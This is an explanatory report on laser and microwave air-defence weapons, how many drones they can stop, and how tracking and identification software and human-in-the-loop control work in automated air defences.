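# Lasers, microwave weapons and automated air defences that outpace their operators, and what human control of them can mean

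## The weapons and the steps of an engagement

Air defence means finding objects approaching through the air, judging which are hostile, and stopping those before they reach a ship, base or city. Most armed forces do it with guns and guided missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Several armed forces have begun to add directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam of laser light or microwaves rather than a projectile.

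Machines took over parts of this work early, because the time to react kept shrinking. In the Second World War, gunners on American ships followed an aircraft by hand, while the Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance the aircraft would fly before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then reduced the time to react further. An object flying at 180 kilometres per hour, the speed of a slow propeller drone, takes 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres, while one flying at 5,000 kilometres per hour takes about seven. The sensors, the weapon and the people must all act within that time.

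### Lasers, microwaves, guns and missiles

A high-energy laser heats one spot on a target until the target fails. Its light arrives almost instantly, but the beam has to stay on the spot for some seconds, the dwell time, before it can move to another target. Drones are the usual target. LOCUST, a 30-kilowatt laser from the American company AeroVironment, can stop medium-sized and large drones several kilometres away, according to company officials quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*. Israel's Iron Beam is intended for mortar rounds and non-ballistic missiles as well as drones, at up to about ten kilometres, according to Zomer (2026) in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*. Cruise missiles, which fly under engine power like small aircraft, are harder to stop. Newsroom America reported that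 the Pentagon awarded $86 million in July 2026 to develop lasers against them and against drones. Ballistic missiles, which a rocket throws onto a high arc, are harder still. In Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome* (2026), the chairman of Iron Beam's maker expects lasers to shoot them down in the coming years. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* gives projections of five or ten years, or longer.

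A high-power microwave weapon emits radio-frequency pulses that disrupt or destroy the electronics of everything vulnerable inside its beam. It is well suited to stopping small drones that arrive in groups. *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes a demonstration in New Mexico in June 2026 in which operators fired a US Army prototype, based on Epirus's Leonidas system, at twelve drones, and all twelve fell. The weapon only works on targets with electronics that the pulses can reach, which simple rockets and mortar shells mostly lack. The operator also cannot strike one object inside the beam and spare its neighbour, so a friendly drone that strays in is as exposed as a hostile one.

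Automated guns and missiles are older and far more common. A close-in weapon system, typically a rapid-fire gun that aims by its own radar, is a ship's last protection against anti-ship missiles. The best-known is the Phalanx, which the US Navy began using at the end of the 1970s, after Egyptian missile boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate some 2,000 close-in systems. Some of these can also fire at small boats. Missiles have a longer range than guns. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets; the American Patriot intercepts aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles; and the American THAAD and the Israeli Arrow are designed to intercept ballistic missiles. Every launch uses up an interceptor that takes a long time to replace.

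### One drone, seven steps

Strictly, an engagement is one use of a weapon against a target, such as a drone flying towards an air base. It starts with the decision to fire and ends with a check of the result. Several steps come before the decision to fire, and a person can take part in any of them.

The first step is to detect the drone. Radar picks up an echo, a radio receiver may pick up the drone's control link, and software separates these signals from birds, rain and ground clutter. People set the sensitivity, and a higher setting detects more drones but also causes more false alarms. A sentry may also hear the drone.

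The system then combines repeated sensor readings into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. Computers do this with little human help in any modern defence, but an operator can correct a track, for example when the software has merged two drones into one or split one drone into two.

Identifying the object means judging whether it is hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. Software compares its speed, height and heading with stored patterns and checks whether it answers a coded radio query, as friendly aircraft should. A person can study the camera picture, look up flight plans or phone a neighbouring unit. Phone calls matter because they can provide information that sensors cannot. In early 2026, American troops in Texas used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to their own country's border agency, which had not told them it was flying.

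The next step is to choose a weapon. A program can rank threats by the time left before they arrive and match each to a weapon by range, weather and remaining ammunition. The operator may accept the match or change it, perhaps to save missiles for a worse threat or to keep wreckage from falling on houses.

Someone or something must then authorise the shot. A person can do so for each target separately or for a group of targets at once. A commander can also do it beforehand, by switching the system to an automatic mode for certain kinds of object in a certain sector of sky. The commander then decides before the drone appears, knowing the type of target to expect but nothing about this particular one.

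Machines handle the firing, since nobody can hold a laser by hand on a palm-sized patch of a moving drone. How much a person can still undo once firing starts depends on the weapon. An operator who notices a mistake can shut off a laser during the dwell time and may save the target. Operators can also abort some missiles in flight, but not shells. A microwave pulse is over long before anyone can react.

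Finally, the system checks the result. The track may drop, slow or vanish, and the camera may show smoke. A microwave hit can leave no visible damage, so the only sign may be the drone falling. If the drone flies on, the operator or the software chooses a weapon again.

When one laser engages one slow drone, the operator is not necessarily the slowest part of this sequence. A trained operator with a clear picture may approve the shot faster than the beam can burn through the drone. That changes when objects arrive together, or when a single burst covers a dozen of them, because the operator still needs time to identify each object, while the weapon no longer takes time for each one.

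### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe what happens between the choice of weapon and the shot. A human is in the loop if the system fires only after a person approves. A human is on the loop if the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can approve or stop the shot, the human is out of the loop.

Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, which can mislead readers. Bode and Watts adopt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and separate the two terms by who picks the target. They count a person who approves a target picked by the software as on the loop, whereas common usage counts that person as in the loop.

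| What the program does | What the person does | Bode and Watts | Common usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Deliberates about a specific target, then starts the attack | in the loop | in the loop |
| Lists possible targets | Chooses from the list | in the loop | in the loop |
| Selects the target | Must approve before the attack | on the loop | in the loop |
| Selects the target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto | on the loop | on the loop |
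| Selects the target and attacks | Nothing | out of the loop | out of the loop |

They put the boundary there because, they argue, when an air defence runs at machine speed, required approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. The operator sees a recommendation, has seconds to find fault with it, and otherwise lets it pass. If that is right, the third and fourth rows differ less in the control room than on paper. The common usage still marks one real difference, which is that if the operator freezes or looks away, the system holds fire in the third row and fires in the fourth.

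Automation alone does not establish any of these positions. The Mark 14 gunsight automated one calculation and left the gunner to pick the aircraft and pull the trigger. Nearly every current system automates tracking and aiming, but that does not by itself make it an autonomous weapon system. The term applies to a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening in those tasks, though governments dispute the exact wording. Phalanx fits this description in its automatic mode, but much less well when a sailor has to approve each target, so autonomy depends on the mode as well as the hardware.

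Bode and Watts define the two words differently again, with an automated function running through a fixed sequence and an autonomous function selecting among several courses of action based on sensor data. They note that a command module of either kind can complete the whole targeting process once someone has switched it on. Human control therefore depends less on how flexible the program is than on how many consecutive steps it runs without a person taking part.

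### Cheap drones and costly interceptors

Interest in directed energy comes largely from the price gap between interceptors and the drones they shoot down. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces fired Patriot and THAAD interceptors at drones that Iran builds for tens of thousands of dollars each, and Lawrence describes the interceptor stocks as significantly drained. A defence that hits every target can still lose if it runs out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. AeroVironment, by contrast, offers a laser shot for under $5. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's Arrow interceptors can cost millions of shekels each and its Iron Dome interceptors tens of thousands, while Zomer puts the cost of an Iron Beam interception at a few shekels.

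Those figures leave out the price of the laser itself. The US Army's contract for the newest LOCUST is worth $464.8 million and covers more than 26 units, according to Bernstein (2026), in *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*. That comes to under $18 million each, if the money buys nothing else. At $18 million, a unit would have to bring down about 600 drones before its cost per drone fell to $30,000, which is roughly what one of the drones costs to build. This comparison understates the laser's value, since the laser also saves interceptors and whatever the drone would have hit. Even so, the cost argument for lasers is much stronger at a place that comes under attack week after week than at a base that sees one suspicious drone a year. Covering a whole country also takes many units, which Zomer suggests as one possible reason for Israel's slow progress.

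Supply is probably the better argument for lasers. A laser can keep firing as long as it has power, cooling and clear air, and an AeroVironment manager told Lawrence that lasers are meant to thin out massed drones so that the expensive missiles remain for harder targets. The low price per shot may also have a drawback, because a commander with only a few expensive interceptors has a reason to make sure of a target before firing, and at $5 a shot most of that reason disappears.

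### Fielding by late 2026

By the end of 2026, directed-energy weapons were in use outside the laboratory, but no defence relied mainly on them. AeroVironment called the US Army's September contract the first US production contract for such weapons. The first unit is due between July and September 2027, and the general in charge told Bernstein that he wants soldiers to have it by spring 2028 at the latest. Earlier versions of LOCUST are already in use, including on the border with Mexico. In March, Keller (2026) reported in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* that the Pentagon's stated aim was to field lasers in quantity within 36 months.

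Congress ordered a separate pilot that will put directed-energy weapons on five bases in Arizona, Texas, Washington State, North Dakota and Missouri. On 5 October the Pentagon chose three lasers and one microwave weapon, Leonidas, for the pilot. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) describes them as the first systems the military will field and test at American bases under the programme. The Pentagon has also invited seven laser makers to a live-fire contest in Utah in mid-December, and the officer in charge wants good results to lead straight to purchase orders, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026).

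Israel has the longest combat record with lasers, but its current capability is unclear. Its forces shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones with lasers in autumn 2024, and the defence ministry declared Iron Beam operational in September 2025. Yet the army made little use of it in the war with Iran, and the air force later explained that it would need 14 batteries to make enough of a difference. In August 2026 a senior defence official told Zomer that the army had received exactly one system and could not yet use it. The Jerusalem Post reported in November that work on more units was going well and that lasers would have a larger role by the end of the year. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, and the later one is largely a forecast.

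In November 2026, Ukraine reported shooting down a jet-powered Russian attack drone with a laser, its first such kill. The laser, Blysk, has a range of about one kilometre, according to its maker. Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, traces the report to a social-media post by an adviser to the president's office, who called the technology very complex and expensive. Cook adds that lasers are much less effective in bad weather.

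In November 2025, Britain agreed a contract worth the equivalent of $414 million to put the DragonFire laser on Royal Navy ships by 2027 (Ruitenberg, 2025, *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA’s drone-frying lasers by 2027*). In July 2026, an official would not confirm that date (Thomas, 2026, *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers*). That November, however, Servaes (2026), in *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials*, still gave 2027 for the first installation on a destroyer.

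The evidence for China is mostly footage that the state chose to release. In August 2026 a Chinese amphibious ship carried a laser called LY-1 during an exercise in the South China Sea, if the media reports relayed in Sputnik Brasil's *Pequim exibe laser LY‑1 em navio anfíbio* (2026) are accurate. In October state television showed an army brigade using lasers and microwaves against a low-flying swarm, then interceptor drones against the drones that got through, then guns against the rest. Feng (2026), in *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, describes the lasers as dazzling the drones, which means blinding their cameras rather than burning through the drones. Feng does not report how many drones each layer stopped.

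## How many targets a laser or a microwave beam can stop

A laser concentrates its power on one small spot, so its capacity is measured in targets per minute. A microwave weapon spreads its power across a patch of sky, so the number of drones it stops depends largely on how many are in that patch when it fires.

### Why a laser takes targets one at a time

GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes high-energy lasers as typically used on one target at a time. The weapon aims its beam with a movable telescope, which has to follow the target until the target fails. Splitting the beam between two drones would gain almost nothing, since each half-strength beam would need at least twice as long to disable its drone.

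The length of the burn follows from an energy balance:

dwell time = (q × A) ÷ (T × P)

Here P is the power leaving the laser and T is the fraction that gets through the air, so T × P is the power on the target. A is the area of the spot, and q is the energy that each square centimetre must receive before the material gives way. This energy depends on the material, its thickness and how much light it reflects; bare aluminium absorbs only about a fifth of a typical beam. The formula is somewhat optimistic, because heat leaks from the spot into the surrounding material. If the beam is too weak, the heat escapes as fast as it arrives, and the target survives however long the beam stays on it.

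Suppose a 30-kilowatt laser fires through air that passes 70 per cent of the light. Its spot covers 100 square centimetres, about the size of a palm, and the drone's skin fails after 600 joules per square centimetre. The spot then needs 60 kilojoules, and at 21 kilowatts that takes 2.9 seconds. The laser must also turn to the next target, and someone or something must confirm that the last one is finished:

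service rate = 1 ÷ (dwell time + time to turn + time to confirm)

With one second for turning and one for confirming, each drone takes about five seconds, so the laser can stop 12 a minute. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any weapon, and they are probably optimistic. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, allows several seconds for turning alone in a passage reprinted by Army Recognition. *The Myth of the ‘Infinite Magazine’*, from the newsletter Laser Wars, assumes five seconds for the burn alone. At that rate, ten drones arriving within 30 seconds would need 50 seconds of burning, and some would get through.

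The example is more sensitive to some changes than to others:

| Change to the example | Dwell time | Total per target | Targets per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 s | 4.9 s | 12 |
| Turning takes 4 seconds, not 1 | 2.9 s | 7.9 s | 8 |
| Haze halves the transmission | 5.7 s | 7.7 s | 8 |
| The target is twice as far away | 16.3 s | 18.3 s | 3 |
| The laser is ten times as powerful | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 26 |

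Distance matters so much because the beam spreads. At twice the distance, the spot is at least twice as wide, so its area is at least four times as large, and the light has to cross twice as much air.

In the example, a 300-kilowatt laser has ten times the power of a 30-kilowatt one but little more than twice the service rate, because turning and confirming still take two seconds. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) lists a 300-kilowatt laser, called Valkyrie, among the weapons at a US demonstration in June 2026. If a person did the confirming, by watching the camera picture for signs of damage, that step might take three seconds. This is about as long as a 30-kilowatt beam needs for each drone. A 300-kilowatt beam needs only a third of a second, so with that laser the person would be by far the slowest part of the cycle.

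The number of drones one laser can stop in a raid is roughly the time they spend within range divided by the average time the laser needs for each. Drones flying at 180 kilometres per hour cross the last three kilometres in 60 seconds. If they all arrive together, a laser that averages five seconds per drone could stop about 12, or six if they flew twice as fast. A second laser doubles the number, provided the two do not fire at the same drone.

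A missile battery can have several interceptors in the air at once, as Laser Wars points out, so it copes better than a laser with a sudden burst of targets. However, it can run out of missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers*, a US destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, some of which hold other weapons, and the crew cannot reload them while the ship is under way. A laser is therefore better suited to attacks that go on for weeks than to a saturation attack that lasts a minute.

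### Weather, heat and power

The transmission in the formula varies from hour to hour. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the light, while haze, dust and sea spray scatter more of it. Fog and storms reduce the beam's range and quality, according to GAO. Laser Wars gives the example of a laser that defeats a drone in three seconds in clear air but may need significantly longer in sea haze, and in some conditions cannot engage at useful ranges.

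Clear air also degrades the beam. Turbulence, which makes distant objects shimmer on a hot day, breaks it into smaller beams that wander apart. Turbulence tends to peak around noon on sunny days and to be weakest an hour or two before sunrise and after sunset. The laser also heats the air in its path, and the warm air acts as a lens that spreads the beam, which is called thermal blooming. Past a certain point, adding power weakens the spot on the target. Wind across the beam reduces blooming by carrying the warm air away, and following a crossing target reduces it by sweeping the beam into cooler air. Neither helps against a drone that flies straight at the laser in still air. The last row of the table is therefore a best case.

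A laser also needs a clear line of sight. Over open water, other limits usually matter more, but on land a low-flying drone may stay hidden behind trees or buildings until it is close. If it appears 300 metres away and approaches at 180 kilometres per hour, the laser has six seconds before it arrives, enough to stop one target in the example.

A laser needs no ammunition, which *What are high-energy laser weapons, and how do they work?* (Boyd, 2024) calls an "infinite magazine". Laser Wars objects that time, stored energy and heat still limit how many targets a laser can stop. The Australian company Electro Optic Systems advertises unlimited shots for its 150-kilowatt Apollo laser on outside power, but only a little over 200 engagements on its own supply. At 12 targets a minute, 200 engagements would take about 17 minutes, which is longer than many raids last.

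Heat may be the tighter limit. After a series of shots, a laser has to reduce its power or pause to let its optics cool. Draft requirements for a planned US Army laser allow it up to four minutes to recover its full capacity. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 12 kilometres in that time, which is more than the laser's range, so it could reach a base that relies on one laser before the weapon has fully recovered.

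### What a microwave beam covers

A microwave beam works more like a floodlight. Its power spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so the power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The electric field, which drives unwanted currents through a drone's circuits, varies with the square root of that power and so falls in simple proportion to distance:

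field strength ∝ √P ÷ (distance × beam width)

P is again the weapon's power, and the beam width is an angle. A drone fails if the field at its circuits exceeds a threshold, which varies by model. Doubling the reach against a given drone therefore takes four times the power. Widening the beam covers more sky, but a beam twice as wide in both directions reaches half as far.

A microwave pulse hits every drone in the beam at once, so it takes the same time against three drones as against fifty. The spacing of the attackers therefore matters as much as the weapon. Forty-nine drones in a square formation take up a patch 60 metres across if they are ten metres apart, and 600 metres across if they are 100 metres apart. If they do not all fit into the beam, the operator has to strike one group after another, and the groups queue as single targets do for a laser, though the queue is much shorter.

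The width of the area that current weapons cover is hard to establish. NextGen Defense cites a report that Leonidas can bring down any drone within a 60-degree arc. At 500 metres, this arc would be about 500 metres wide. But in a demonstration described by Epirus (2025), the weapon struck three drones on the left, then redirected its beam to strike three on the right. This suggests that the beam is narrower than the sector it can turn through.

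GAO warns that wide-beam weapons affect everything in an area, "whether friend or foe". Epirus reports an apparent exception from the same demonstration. Two drones flew close together, a spectator chose the one on the right, and Leonidas brought it down while the other flew on. The company credits precise control of the waveform, but it does not give the distance between the drones, and the second may have been outside the strong part of the beam. Even if the control is as good as Epirus says, the operator must know which drone to spare and be able to keep the beam off it, which is much harder with 49 drones than with two.

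Identification has not sped up to match. *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025* (Sandall, 2025) describes soldiers using an infrared camera to confirm targets before striking them with the Army's microwave weapon. A camera zoomed in far enough to identify one small drone shows few of the others, so an operator who wanted to check every object in the beam would still have to do so one by one before firing.

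Microwaves pass through haze and fog much better than laser light, but their range is short. Britain's RapidDestroyer works up to one kilometre away, a distance a drone at 180 kilometres per hour crosses in 20 seconds. Hills and buildings block the beam, and hard surfaces can reflect it in unintended directions. The weapon also needs a large power supply, which restricts where a truck-mounted version can go.

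### The published tests

Epirus has published the most detailed results. On 26 August 2025, at Camp Atterbury in Indiana, the first generation of its Leonidas weapon, a 2022 design, brought down all 61 drones it was fired at. The company ran the event for invited guests from the US government and nine allied countries. The crew brought down two groups of three drones, one pair, and a single drone over a chosen safe zone, and struck three more drones at different distances at once. Finally, a single pulse stopped 49 drones of two types. Epirus says it worked within the site's range restrictions and arranged the event for in-person viewing, but it gives no distances, speeds or spacing.

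The score of 61 out of 61 is weaker evidence than it looks, because drones hit by the same pulse are not independent trials. Epirus describes seven engagements, all successful. A weapon that failed one time in three would still succeed in all seven in about one of every 17 such tests. The finale does show that one pulse can stop several dozen drones under favourable conditions.

The Pentagon demonstration at which the Leonidas-based prototype brought down all 12 drones took place on 23 June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Demonstrates Directed Energy Weapons at White Sands* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attended with the department's research chief, Emil Michael. According to Scoles, Hegseth operated a LOCUST laser and defeated one drone. Keller lists two further lasers at the event, of 50 and 300 kilowatts, and a microwave version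 of the Coyote interceptor, which flies towards its targets and so avoids much of the beam's weakening with distance. An unnamed Pentagon official told Keller the event had confirmed that lasers in particular can defeat dense attacks, but a single drone is weak evidence for that claim.

British soldiers first fired RapidDestroyer, a radiofrequency weapon, in December 2024, in a trial sponsored by Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the defence ministry's procurement body. DE&S's *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time* puts the energy cost at less than ten pence a shot. A larger trial followed at the Manorbier range in west Wales. DE&S's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* reports that soldiers of 106 Regiment Royal Artillery took down two swarms in one engagement; press accounts put each swarm at eight drones. CBS News reported in April 2025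 that the government called the trial the army's largest exercise against drone swarms to date. The weapon immobilised more than 100 drones across all the trials, but DE&S does not say how many flew, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from its account. The sergeant who fired the weapon said it was easy to use and would be a great asset with more range and power.

The US Air Force had earlier tested a similar weapon, THOR, which fits into a six-metre shipping container. The Air Force's research laboratory built THOR in 18 months for $18 million and began testing it in 2019. On 5 April 2023 the laboratory fired it at a simulated swarm at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The laboratory announced that THOR had engaged multiple targets, but did not disclose how many fell or at what distance.

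In April 2025 the US Army took its Leonidas-based weapon to the Philippines for its first test in a tropical climate. The battery commander told Sandall that the unit had defeated drone swarms with "layered effects", which included a second anti-drone system used alongside the microwaves. Sandall gives no drone counts for either system. In November 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* that Ejderha, a weapon from the Turkish company Aselsan, had disabled 51 drones at once. These drones take their commands through an optical fibre, so there is no radio link to jam.

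Public laser results mostly concern single targets. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the USS *Portland* shot down a drone in May 2020 and that a Navy laser later shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile. A timed test of one laser against a dozen drones arriving together would be far more useful for judging how many targets a laser can stop in a given time.

### Shielded drones, clutter and bystanders

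Conditions in the microwave tests favour the weapon, because the crew knows roughly when and from where the drones will come, and the drones fly close enough together to fit in the beam. Attackers have reason to give less warning and to spread their drones out. Drones that navigate by themselves can follow separate paths and arrive from several sides, so that no single pulse covers many of them.

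It is also unclear how resistant the drones were to microwaves. Epirus describes its two types of drone as representative of real threats but does not name them, and neither Epirus nor DE&S mentions drones with shielded electronics. Shielding raises the field needed to disable a drone, and if the required field doubles, the weapon's reach halves. The Turkish test does not resolve this, because an optical fibre protects a drone against jamming but may leave its circuits as exposed to microwaves as any others.

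A test range also keeps out the birds, balloons and friendly aircraft that clutter ordinary airspace. Scoles reports that in February 2026, US border officials near El Paso fired a LOCUST laser at what they took for a threatening drone but may have been a party balloon. A laser fired in error hits one object at a time, while a microwave weapon fired in error can bring down everything vulnerable in a patch of sky.

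A drone also keeps moving after its electronics fail. Falling from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour could travel some 200 metres in that time, though air resistance would shorten the distance. If it carries explosives, they may still go off when it lands. Epirus showed that it could drop one drone inside a chosen zone, but that is little evidence of where 49 would land.

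The effect on electronics on the ground may be the hardest thing to test. Phones, vehicles and medical devices could lie in or behind the beam, and near an airport so could aircraft. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, nevertheless expects stadiums and airports to need Leonidas, according to NextGen Defense. The Federal Aviation Administration took part in a live-fire safety assessment of a laser at White Sands in 2026 and found that it posed minimal risk to air traffic, according to the Pentagon release *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026). That finding does not apply to Leonidas, because its beam is far wider and is designed to damage electronics.

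## How software tracks, identifies and ranks many targets

Lasers, microwave weapons and missiles depend on software that works out where the objects in the sky are, what they are and which to stop first. This software can easily follow hundreds of well-separated objects but is much less reliable when they bunch together. Even a perfect track does not show whether an object is hostile.

### From readings to tracks

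Each time a radar scans a patch of sky, it produces a set of readings, each giving a slightly inaccurate distance and direction. Some readings come from birds, rain or electrical noise. A rotating radar repeats this every few seconds, and the software has to work out which readings belong to the same object.

Tracking software matches new readings to existing tracks by prediction. For each track, it calculates where the object should be now if it has kept its course and speed, then searches for a new reading within a zone around that point, called the gate. If it finds one, it adds the reading to the track and corrects the estimated position and velocity. A reading that fits no track may come from a new object, so the software opens a tentative track for it. If a track gets no readings for several scans in a row, often about three, the software deletes it.

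Tentative tracks usually stay off the operator's screen. Under a common rule, the software confirms a track once three of the last five radar scans have produced a matching reading. If the radar scans every two seconds, confirmation takes at least four seconds from the first reading, and a drone at 180 kilometres per hour flies 200 metres in that time. A looser rule would show drones sooner, but also more birds and noise.

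The usual tool for the correction is the Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. For a single distance, it works like this:

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the program predicts that a drone is 2,900 metres away, with a typical error of 20 metres, and the radar measures 2,880 metres, with a typical error of 10 metres. The variances are 400 and 100, so the gain is 0.8 and the new estimate is 2,884 metres. Its typical error is about nine metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. A full filter does the same for position and velocity in three dimensions.

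The filter works less well when a drone manoeuvres. After a long straight flight, the calculated prediction error becomes so small that the filter gives new readings little weight. If the drone then turns sharply, the estimate lags behind and the drone may leave the gate. Engineers therefore add a little uncertainty to each prediction, which makes the track noisier but quicker to follow a turn.

None of this takes much computing for a single object. The radar of Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In a simulation described in *A Solution for Large-scale Multi-object Tracking*, Beard, Vo and Vo (2018) tracked more than a million objects at once on off-the-shelf computers by dividing the objects into small groups that the program could process separately. A simulation cannot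 show what a real radar would pick up, but this one suggests that the number of objects is not the main obstacle. It is harder to track objects so close together that the same reading could have come from more than one of them.

### Crossing paths and dense swarms

When two drones cross, each one's radar reading may fall inside both gates, and the program has to decide which reading belongs to which track. If any reading may be false and the radar may have missed any drone, three tracks and three readings can be matched in 34 ways, seven of each in about 131,000, and ten of each in about 235 million. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021) puts the practical limit for weighing every combination at about seven targets, beyond which trackers have to take shortcuts.

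Different tracking methods make different errors. One classical method averages over the plausible ways to match sensor readings to tracks, so the tracks of two drones flying side by side tend to drift together until they are indistinguishable. Another picks the most likely sequence of matchings. It tends to assign the left-hand reading to the left-hand track even when measurement noise has swapped the two, so it places the drones further apart than they are. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) compared both with belief propagation, a newer method that approximates the average with much less computation. In four simulated scenarios, belief propagation pushed no tracks apart and merged them much less than the averaging method did.

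A better matching method helps less when several drones produce a single reading. The simulated radar in *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), which uses mobile-phone signals as its source, cannot separate two drones by distance unless their signal paths differ by more than about eight metres. Two drones ten metres apart can have almost equal paths, and the radar must then separate them by direction or speed. Saucan, Meyer and Willett warn in *Gaussian Belief Propagation for Tracking With Unresolved Measurements* (2026) that trackers often lose objects if they do not allow for such merged readings. For ten objects and ten readings, an exact calculation that allows for them takes on the order of ten billion steps, while their approximation takes about 100,000. The approximation still needs more than 400 million steps for 20 of each, so a large swarm would have to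 be split into smaller groups.

Radars can also miss slow drones. To remove echoes from the ground, they filter out echoes from anything that is barely moving towards or away from them. In the first scenario of the mobile-phone study, the three drones were far enough apart to tell apart, but the slowest spent 38 per cent of the time in this filter's blind zone and the system reported only two. Small drones also reflect little of the radar's signal, and *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) notes that the filters may therefore fail to separate them from the background.

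Other sensors can fill some of the gaps. In a field trial described in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025), a radar followed a drone for nearly its whole flight, but the radar's accuracy fell beyond about 800 metres. Removing the poor long-range readings reduced its coverage of the flight by 22.7 per cent. Receivers that located the drone by its radio signals did best where the radar was weakest, but they updated only about every four seconds.

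Swarms are hard to track with cameras too. In video taken from aircraft, distant drones are tiny and detection software often misses them, which makes tracks break off or switch from one drone to another. *EECTracker* (Chu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the swarm's shared motion to estimate where a missed drone should be. The program outperformed earlier trackers on two sets of test videos, but it should help least when drones fly separate paths.

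These errors affect identification as well as aiming, because the system attaches its identification to the track. If a friendly drone and a hostile one cross and their tracks swap, the label "friend" moves to the hostile drone, and the friendly one becomes a target. A microwave weapon can still hit a cluster that the radar shows as one object, but its crew may not know how many drones it contains or whether one of them is friendly.

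### How a system decides what an object is

The most direct evidence of an aircraft's identity comes from its transponder, a radio device that answers a coded query. Military versions are called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is not, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and many small drones carry none. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) quotes a US Defense Science Board finding that IFF "performed very poorly" with Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

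Identification then depends on how the crew treats a contact that does not answer. A US Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at any such contact. If time was short, however, they were to assume that it was an enemy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the passage as evidence that the Navy taught its sailors to doubt their equipment. The passage also shows how a lack of time can lead a crew to identify a contact as hostile because it did not answer.

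Software can also identify an object by comparing its flight profile with stored patterns. This takes almost no time and works on objects that send no signal. It fails when a harmless object fits a dangerous pattern, as when Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Bode and Watts list track classification among the known weaknesses that operators need to understand.

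Radio emissions can identify a target more specifically. An aircraft's radar or a drone's control link may reveal the model, and the control link sometimes also reveals the pilot's position. A drone that navigates by itself or receives commands through an optical fibre may emit no radio signals.

Image classifiers are the newest source of evidence. Developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it can assign a score to each possible class, such as bird, quadcopter or fixed-wing drone. The system then acts on the highest score, or only on scores above a set threshold. An object's appearance may give little indication of who is flying it, because both sides in a war can buy the same quadcopter.

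Machine learning is used mainly in sensing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in military decision support from hand-written rules to models trained on data, including models that recognise aircraft in live sensor feeds. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) reports that machine learning now helps Aegis filter noise out of the radar picture, which is particularly useful against cheap drones.

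Public descriptions suggest that Aegis and Patriot assign an identity using something much closer to fixed rules. Kahn and colleagues list the inputs as position, speed, the IFF reply and, in some modes, course or radio emissions. Fixed rules have the advantage that an engineer can trace why an object met them. They can still be wrong, and a learned filter earlier in the process can change which objects reach them.

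### What a small error rate means at a quiet base

If 200 harmless objects pass a base each day and the software wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of them hostile, it will raise one false alarm every five days on average.

Over a year this adds up to 73 false alarms. If the base also sees one hostile drone a year, and the software always recognises it, only one alarm in 74 is real. In a raid by 50 drones within an hour, almost every alarm would be real, even with the same error rate, because only about eight harmless objects would pass in that hour.

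Cutting the false alarms to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 73,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the software met that rate, testers would need to see roughly 220,000 harmless objects pass without a false alarm, which is three years of traffic at this base. Requiring stronger evidence before the software labels an object hostile would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more hostile drones.

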